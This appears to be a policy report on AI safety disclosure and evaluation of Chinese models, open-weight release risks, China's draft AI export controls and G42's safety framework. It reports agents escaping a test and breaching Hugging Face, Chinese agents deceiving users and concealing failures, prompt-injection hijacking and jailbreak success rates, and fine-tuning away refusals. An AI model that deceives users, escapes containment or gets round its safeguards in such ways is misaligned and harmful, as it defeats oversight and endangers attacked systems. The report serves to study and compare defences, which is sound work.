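The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which carried Reuters' account of the report. Six of them had signed China's domestic safety pledge in their own names, promising to disclose their safety measures.

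| Releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

The other 13 releases apparently came with some statement about safety that fell short of the counting rule.

SemiAnalysis listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (the documentation developers publish alongside a model), release notes and technical reports for safety results. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, a release counted only if the developer had published a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to attacks on the safeguards, privacy,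 refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

That last part of the rule pushes the percentage down. A developer that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest gets credit for one release in ten. The rule is defensible because a smaller or retrained version can behave differently from the flagship, but it means the 3.6% partly reflects how many variants Chinese companies release. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies, since the companies name and count their versions differently.

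The period covered also starts almost four years before the domestic pledge, so the total can't show whether companies disclosed more after signing. A breakdown by year would be more useful for that.

Two other findings are harder to discount. Of the 31 results, 22 came out after the model's launch, which is late for any model and too late for one whose weights people have already downloaded. SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This second finding does not depend on the number of small variants, and it concerns the models for which such tests matter most.

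SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches, but a count of every size, version and research model they have released would probably include many without a result of their own. The 3.6% therefore can't support a claim that American companies disclose a certain number of times as much as Chinese ones.

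### Tests that companies keep private

A company that has published no test results may still have run tests. Chinese companies must test their chatbots and submit the results to the authorities before a public launch, but the authorities do not publish them. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan says this "battery of testing" takes many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political content and social issues. Much of the unpublished testing therefore probably concerns content, though companies may also be running private tests on weapons or cyberattacks.

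Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, concludes that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority. Several people Asia Society spoke to argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. They may be partly right, since thorough evaluations use a lot of computing power, but people who want the restrictions lifted have a reason to make this argument. Publishing the results of tests already run would take almost no computing power.

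DeepSeek's public documentation is an example of what SemiAnalysis excluded. According to Arab48, the company describes safety evaluations, adversarial tests and internal risk management systems, and admits that its models can produce false information. Customers can learn from this that DeepSeek has a safety process, but not how any particular model performed in the tests.

DeepSeek has also published at least one unfavorable safety result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a newsletter article on Chinese governance, cites a figure from the company's technical papers showing that attacks on its model's refusals succeeded up to three times as often as attacks on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. Such a system can protect users of DeepSeek's own service, but people who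 download the model's weights don't get it. DeepSeek still deserves credit for publishing the figure, which lets readers question the fix.

### American tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks.

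CAISI tested for agent hijacking by giving agents ordinary tasks and planting malicious instructions in the material they had to handle. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a second test, which used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

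The second result is easier to interpret than the ratio of 12, which could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Both results are for models from 2025. DeepSeek has since released V4, and CAISI rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5, but that rating measured the model's capabilities, not whether it would refuse to do harm.

CAISI has also checked a Chinese developer's own claims. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in 2026, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding and cyber tasks. But on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Although Zhipu's claim concerned performance, not safety, the result is a reason to want outside confirmation of developers' own safety scores.

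### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The most detailed evidence on a recent Chinese model comes from the British and American institutes' joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model launched. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. The first milestones include reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run anything on the target machine. The institutes also used the simulated company network in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once.

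| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76%, average |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most capable |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier, scored 24% on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

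The institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. Moonshot still released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores draw on more tasks. The institutes also did not name the American models in the comparison, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Readers therefore can't reproduce the average that Kimi K3 trails, though they can check its own score against a public benchmark.

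Irregular, a private tester, reached a compatible result with other tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. Kimi K3 kept track of where it was in an attack, read its tools' feedback correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. But in some vulnerability-research runs, it found promising leads and did not develop them into a confirmed security impact. This is consistent with its failure to reach code execution in the institutes' tests.

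### What Chinese testers have found

Tests by Chinese organisations matter because nobody can dismiss them as American efforts to discredit a rival, and their results are often unflattering. CAICT's July 2025 evaluation covered 15 models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) and rated only four below medium risk. In CAICT's test of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code.

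CAICT reports most of these results anonymously, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. This is a weakness because a bank choosing a coding model, for example, can learn that some models on the market are dangerous but not which ones. CAICT depends on companies' cooperation and may have to offer anonymity to get it. But anonymity also removes most of the commercial pressure to improve that a published score would create.

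CAICT has since turned to testing agents. According to ChinAI's summary of its benchmark for the second quarter of 2026, the agents' content security was generally under control, apart from some invented answers, but they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. One would expect this pattern if companies train their models for the tests that regulators require, but it could also mean that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, which is a problem for developers everywhere. Reuters reported in autumn 2026 that Chinese agents had deceived users and concealed failures in tests, and compared this with earlier concerns about advanced American systems.

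Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia launched it with a report on the third quarter of 2025, and it was the first platform in China devoted to catastrophic risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the platform is needed because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody verifies them, while one-off tests by outsiders can't show whether risk is rising or falling.

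A regular series of evaluations using the same tests would address both complaints. It would also partly fill the gap that SemiAnalysis found, because Concordia AI can test an open-weight model whether or not its developer publishes anything about it. But Concordia AI usually has to wait until a model is public, and its tests can show that a company released a dangerous model but not whether the company knew it was dangerous.

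### How Moonshot responded

Moonshot has signed neither pledge. On 27 July, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, told Moonshot that users could bypass the safeguards on two of its models and get them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard sent more information about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC had approached it for comment, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed the BBC's reporting.

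Moonshot then opened an internal review, began talks with Mindgard and welcomed independent evaluation. It also said its models usually refused such requests in its own tests, which may be true, since a model can refuse plain requests and still answer a determined attacker. Mindgard had not established whether the answers would have helped anyone in practice, so the report was evidence of weak safeguards, not of a model that had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. But Moonshot acted only after a journalist's call, which suggests it had no working process for handling such reports.

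Moonshot went further on 24 October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but had kept general coding material. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The company promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, another Reuters report.

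The method suits an open-weight developer because users find it harder to restore a skill the model lacks than to remove its refusals. Moonshot also published a figure for the effect, which most Chinese developers don't do when they launch a model.

The filtering's effect looks modest, though. The fall in the success rate from 90.5% to 81.0% cuts the odds of success from about 9.5:1 to 4.3:1, a factor of 2.2. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points is a tenfold change in the odds, that would be about 140 points, compared with the 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. This conversion is rough because the tests differ, but the filtering seems to have made the model less useful to an attacker without making it harmless. By Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor.

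In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a model launch. He also notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders could not check its numbers before the weights came out. Maier thinks K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If he is right, the filtering would have left in place whatever the base model had already learned about hacking.

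Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest the company has come to setting a threshold, but the threshold rises whenever a competitor advances the frontier. If the frontier includes closed American models, Kimi K3 was far below it in July, and Moonshot could keep releasing stronger hacking models as long as OpenAI or Anthropic stayed ahead. If it includes only open-weight models, a model that outperforms Kimi K3 might already have crossed it. G42's biology threshold, by contrast, does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model.

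The announcement came a week after China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft rules appeared, so they can't explain the decision, though the company may have anticipated them. A freely downloadable model with strong hacking skills might conflict with such rules, which gives Moonshot a commercial reason as well as a safety one to keep the limits.

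### How far to trust the comparisons

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on chips for China. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Commercial testers have interests too, since Irregular and Mindgard both work in AI security and alarming findings are good publicity. These interests don't show that the results are wrong. The British institute shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 work, the main benchmark is public, and a private company reached similar conclusions with different tests. The DeepSeek figures depend more on trusting CAISI, although DeepSeek itself has published a relatively high rate of successful attacks, which is consistent with them.

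Bias can also affect how people read test results. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans anxious about losing a race to China seize on selective evidence that China is catching up, even when evaluations consistently show its models behind. The same anxiety could lead people to treat every failed safety test of a Chinese model as a sign of hostile intent. It helps to judge capability and safety separately. For example, Kimi K3's low ExploitBench score suggests the model can do less harm, but it isn't evidence about whether Moonshot's precautions are good or bad.

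Comparing open models with closed ones is harder. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. That made the capability comparison fair, but the assessment can't show how much better, if at all, the American safeguards would have worked. Someone planning an attack would care how Kimi K3, as anyone can download it, compares with an American model with its safeguards switched on. Kimi K3 could well be the more useful of the two despite its lower score.

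The measured capability gap may be slightly too wide. UK AISI acknowledged that its study of open-weight models probably underestimates them a little, because it did not tune its methods to each model. The network test also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which puts models that use many tokens per step at a disadvantage. However, every model would probably do worse against a real company, because the test network is undefended and contains a deliberate route for the attacker.

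American developers have had failures too. Australia reported in autumn 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. The incidents listed in China's governance framework include the kinds of behaviour that American developers have reported in their models. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, no company scored above a C, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. All the Chinese companies scored in the D range, but the reviewers gave them credit for rules that American companies did not face, such as mandatory content labels and incident reporting. The institute's July 2026 edition found that American safety frameworks were fuller than before but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

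Chinese models also differ widely in how well they resist attempts to get round their safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports test results from Holistic AI, which sells AI testing. MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude resisted every attempt, and GPT-4.5 resisted 97%. A DeepSeek model resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42%, and two Alibaba models 84% and 32%. DeepSeek's score is far better than CAISI's 2025 result would suggest, probably because the testers used different models and attacks, so neither figure describes DeepSeek's models in general. A buyer can therefore learn little about a model's safeguards from knowing that it is Chinese, or even that it is Alibaba's.

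## Open-weight release and what it does to safety promises

Most of the safeguards in a frontier safety framework work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, which limits what they could credibly promise if they wrote a framework.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek released R1 openly in January 2025. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product, on why. Li said DeepSeek had shown that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from paid access. He also said that Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. Customers who run the weights on their own machines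 don't have to send data to China.

Open-weight release has won users for Chinese developers. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Download counts are a loose measure of use, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same files many times. Singapore's decision to build a model for its national AI programme on Qwen is better evidence of trust.

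Chinese companies are also short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much as America. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that scarce chips make it hard to serve users while training the next model. If a developer publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for users on their own chips.

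The behaviour of larger companies partly fits this explanation. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own paid service. But Alibaba went back to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8, so having plenty of servers doesn't alone determine whether a company keeps its models closed.

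Developers are now trying to earn more from their open-weight models. Brand and Lambert (2026) found in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that leading Chinese developers were tightening their licences while Google and Meta loosened theirs. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from companies that run Kimi K3 for customers, and MiniMax requires one from M3 users above a certain revenue.

The Chinese government has reasons to encourage open release. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main offer to developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will also accept the technical standards that come with them. Published weights also let Chinese officials, banks and soldiers run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.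 None of this proves that officials drove the companies' decisions, and Li attributes Zhipu's change of mind to DeepSeek's success and foreign customers.

### Which safeguards survive

Suppose a criminal wants a model's help breaking into a company's network. The table shows which safeguards apply on a hosted service and which remain if the criminal downloads the weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | With downloaded weights |
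|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The criminal has to trick the model | The criminal can train them away |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs them on every request | None, unless whoever runs the model adds them |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can shut the criminal out | No account exists |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot repeated attempts | The developer sees nothing |
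| Repair and withdrawal | One change reaches every user | Old copies keep working |
| Removal of dangerous training data | The model lacks some skills | The gap remains until someone trains the skill back in |

Refusals are the only one of the first five that is released with the weights. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its parameters, so a user can weaken it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can strip safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily. The developer of a hosted service can at least respond when users find a new way around its safeguards. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open model at once. A developer may publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to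 install it.

Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, holds up best, but it also makes the model less useful to security engineers, who rely on much of the same knowledge as attackers.

A licence can add a further safeguard, but only against people who obey it. GLM-5.3's licence requires companies that offer models as a service to pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially, if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in 12 months. This might make a large cloud provider more careful, but it does not apply to smaller hosts.

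Hardware also limits who can run open-weight models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade report, put the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB and called the hurdle brutal. A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people can't run such models at a scale that would threaten China's security. This is a fair point about lone hobbyists, but an organised group can rent machines. Volunteers also shrink the models, and Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3.

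### Why the decision rests on tests before release

A model might complete two attack tasks out of 100 for ordinary users, and 30 once testers have trained away its refusals. A developer that hosts the model can argue that the real risk is closer to the first number, as long as its filters and monitoring work, but one that publishes the weights should plan for the second. Under clause IV of the Seoul commitments, a signatory has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards stays below its threshold. Safeguards reduce the risk of an open-weight model very little, so the judgement depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

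The developer also has to make that judgement before it publishes the weights, whereas a company that finds a problem in a hosted model a month after launch can still fix it.

Even a thorough test of a model can go out of date if the model is trained further. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a model with the same base as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from further training. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym's 869 tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105.

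GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone could have started from the same point as Zhipu, but few could have built the large and varied collection of simulated workspaces the company needed to train the model. A well-funded intelligence agency might manage it. A developer that wants its pre-release test results to stay valid for a year or two therefore has to estimate what skilled people could add to the model and leave a margin for it.

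### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Zhipu published the weights on 28 August.

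Zhipu wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber skills had "developed faster than we expected". It had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), it had not planned for how much better the model also became at exploiting them. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American models remained far ahead on ExploitBench, at 78.0% and 76.5%.

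The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a head start. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But a two-week delay is short for organisations that are slow to install fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by comparison, require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publication.

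Outsiders also can't tell whether the two-week review changed the model or only delayed its release. The model card contains benchmark scores but no safety test results, and it doesn't describe any safeguard that Zhipu added because of the tests. Zhipu also didn't name a score that would have led it to withhold the weights. Hugging Face has since counted more than 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month.

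Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial interest in saying so, and DeepLearning.AI suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code in any of the British and American institutes' ExploitBench tasks. But that result offers only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark in Zhipu's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

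### Inspection and defence

The defensive case for open weights is strong, and the best example comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code.

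The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending that data out, even if the filters had allowed the requests.

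In Framework 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models on similar grounds, listing poor judgement of context and safety rules that users can't adjust among their weaknesses. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency and to keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

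Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Uren notes that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, so the attacker was never under the rules that hampered the defenders. Providers could also reduce the problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted model. GLM-5.2 analyzed the logs successfully even though its ExploitBench score is less than half of GLM-5.3's. Reading logs and writing exploits are different skills, so the case supports having good open models available but is much weaker support for publishing the ones best at attacks.

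Open weights also help outside evaluators. A researcher who has the weights can test a model as often as needed, remove its refusals to see what it can do without them, and publish the results without the developer's permission. When the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. But testing that starts on release day comes too late to influence the release. Zhipu's arrangement with its security partners is a better approach, provided that the partners can report what they find.

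### How Beijing weighs openness against control

In a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers concluded that China was committed to open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Cheung and Wang see Beijing's support for open weights as a calculated strategy, whereas Webster sees a tension that the government has not yet resolved.

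Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, since the state already closely monitors online activity and some political constraints are built into the models' weights. He thinks a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help could change officials' minds. Officials may also expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would leave time to block a Chinese release. They have less reason to expect this with finding software flaws, where GLM-5.3 had already caught up by Zhipu's own measure.

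Chinese scholars have proposed a middle way, which Cheung and Wang call tiered governance. At a meeting in May 2026 organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Companies would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid companies to publish weights that someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. A strict reading of the condition on computer flaws would have kept GLM-5.3 closed, along with many weaker coding models.

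These proposals are not law, but the government had begun to move in the same direction. By early July the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. Under the main test for large models, a model that meets any one of three criteria would need a licence before its owner could export the weights, key checkpoints, source code or architecture (ChinaTalk, 2026).

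| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| A place in the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft doesn't name a ranking |

The first two tests measure size, and GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, falls well short of the second. The third could still apply to it, since the top-ten ranking might be based on overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use or even safety, in which case a model could need an export licence because it was unusually safe. ChinaTalk thinks these controls are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

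Other items deal with danger more directly. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries would prohibit exports of AI that meets set performance levels and generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools for finding vulnerabilities would need a licence, as would models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treats this data test and the size threshold as one condition, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) treats them as separate, which would bring more models under control.

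The exceptions in the proposed controls matter as much to open-weight developers as the rules do. A ministry spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source development and sharing*. Exports connected with open-source development would receive automatic licences, so they could go ahead once the company had registered them. If the final rules keep this arrangement, officials will get advance notice of a large open release but won't necessarily assess its dangers. Chen's proposal, by contrast, includes a security assessment for frontier technology. It is also unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws would count as exporting a tool for finding them.

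The announcement's registration rule took effect at once and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad, or pass control of them to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. The rule also covers exports already under way, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The announcement doesn't make clear whether a free public download counts, though the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

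The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note posted on 1 December, describes the scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls* (2026), posted on 3 December, calls the changes a proposal. The firms may have written these notes some weeks before posting them, so they are weaker evidence than a ministry statement. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish their largest models quickly while the draft is pending, because the licensing rules would not cover weights that are already public.

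## Safety frameworks of developers in the Gulf

Two signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based in Abu Dhabi, and only G42 has kept its promise to publish a framework. G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February, four days before the Paris summit opened. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the open-weight Falcon models, had not published one when METR compiled its lists of frameworks late that year. Those lists include no Saudi framework either.

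### What G42 counts as too dangerous

G42 drew up the framework with advice from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. METR later found that the text contains all nine elements, but its earlier advice to G42 weakens that endorsement. There is no sign that G42 has revised the framework. METR marks Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as updated but not G42's, and G42's download page lists no version.

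G42's framework sets thresholds in two areas, one of which is biology. The biology threshold covers help that would let a novice develop a biological weapon, and help with designing novel biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. The second condition doesn't depend on the user's skill, so it could apply to specialist software that only trained biologists can operate. G42 acknowledges that researchers have done less work on testing such tools, and plans to develop measures for them over time.

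A model reaches G42's cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage, according to the text METR quotes. The threshold looks low because it includes unsecured targets. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, once completed a whole attack on a simulated network with no defenders. Whether that would meet the threshold depends on how G42's staff interpret "powerful" and "critical damage".

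G42 has described the scope of its framework inconsistently. In its press release, G42 said the thresholds also cover risks from autonomous decision-making, and it repeated this in October 2025. But the framework's initial list contains only biology and cyberattacks, and G42's website mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential additions. G42 has therefore not set a threshold for anything close to loss of control. The framework also has no separate threshold for chemical weapons, although G42 tests for chemical risks.

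### Two sets of safeguards

G42 grades its safeguards on two four-level scales, one for misuse of models that customers can access and one for theft of model weights and sensitive data.

| Level | Goal for deployed models | Goal for securing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, with nothing new for catastrophic risk | Nothing new, and the weights may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft is highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups |
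| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | The weights are safe from concerted, state-supported theft |
| 4 | The model resists concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse | The weights are safe from concerted, state-supported theft |

G42's deployment levels become stricter in a fairly clear order, but its security levels don't, because G42 describes the goals of levels 3 and 4 in almost the same words and already mentions state-sponsored thieves at level 2. The measures listed on its website make the security levels a little easier to tell apart. Level 2 includes access controls and simulated attacks, while level 3 adds encryption, approval by several people for access, and a "zero-trust" network that checks every request, even from inside the company. For level 4, G42 promises only maximum security measures, so an auditor would have little to check.

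If G42 can't reach the deployment level that a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The pause makes sense because further training would make a stolen copy more dangerous. The deployment rule is weaker than clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which rules out deployment altogether. "Restricted" could mean that G42 withholds the model from everyone, or only that it limits who can use it.

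### One biology result and its consequences

Under the workflow in G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff first decide how critical a new model's risks are and flag frontier models for independent review. A separate team then tests the model and documents the results, and committees must approve it before launch.

The testers find that students who have taken one introductory biology course can use the model to work out how to produce a dangerous pathogen, so the model has crossed the biology threshold. Level 2 of the deployment goals fits the case most closely because it concerns users who try to get weapons advice. G42 adds that level's measures, which are real-time monitoring, filters on users' requests and software that detects unusual behaviour.

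G42's testers then attack the protected model. It refuses all 200 plain requests for help with the pathogen but answers 40 of 200 that use a known jailbreak. A determined user would need about five attempts on average to get an answer, which most people would call reliable. But the goal doesn't include a number, so a manager under pressure could argue that one success in five isn't reliable. If the committee accepts the testers' interpretation, G42 has to restrict deployment, perhaps by offering the model only to vetted hospitals while it improves the filters.

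The result would also affect how G42 stores the model. If hired attackers copied the weights using a stolen staff password, the model would fall short of security level 2, and G42 would have to pause its development until it had fixed the weakness. G42 also could not release the weights openly, since it mentions that possibility only at level 1. This is the clearest restriction on open weights in any non-Western company's frontier safety framework.

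### Who decides inside the company

At launch, G42 put a Frontier AI Governance Board in charge of compliance, safety protocols and incidents. The four people it named, all G42 employees, were its chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. The board's leader, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 AI business that had developed the group's safety tests.

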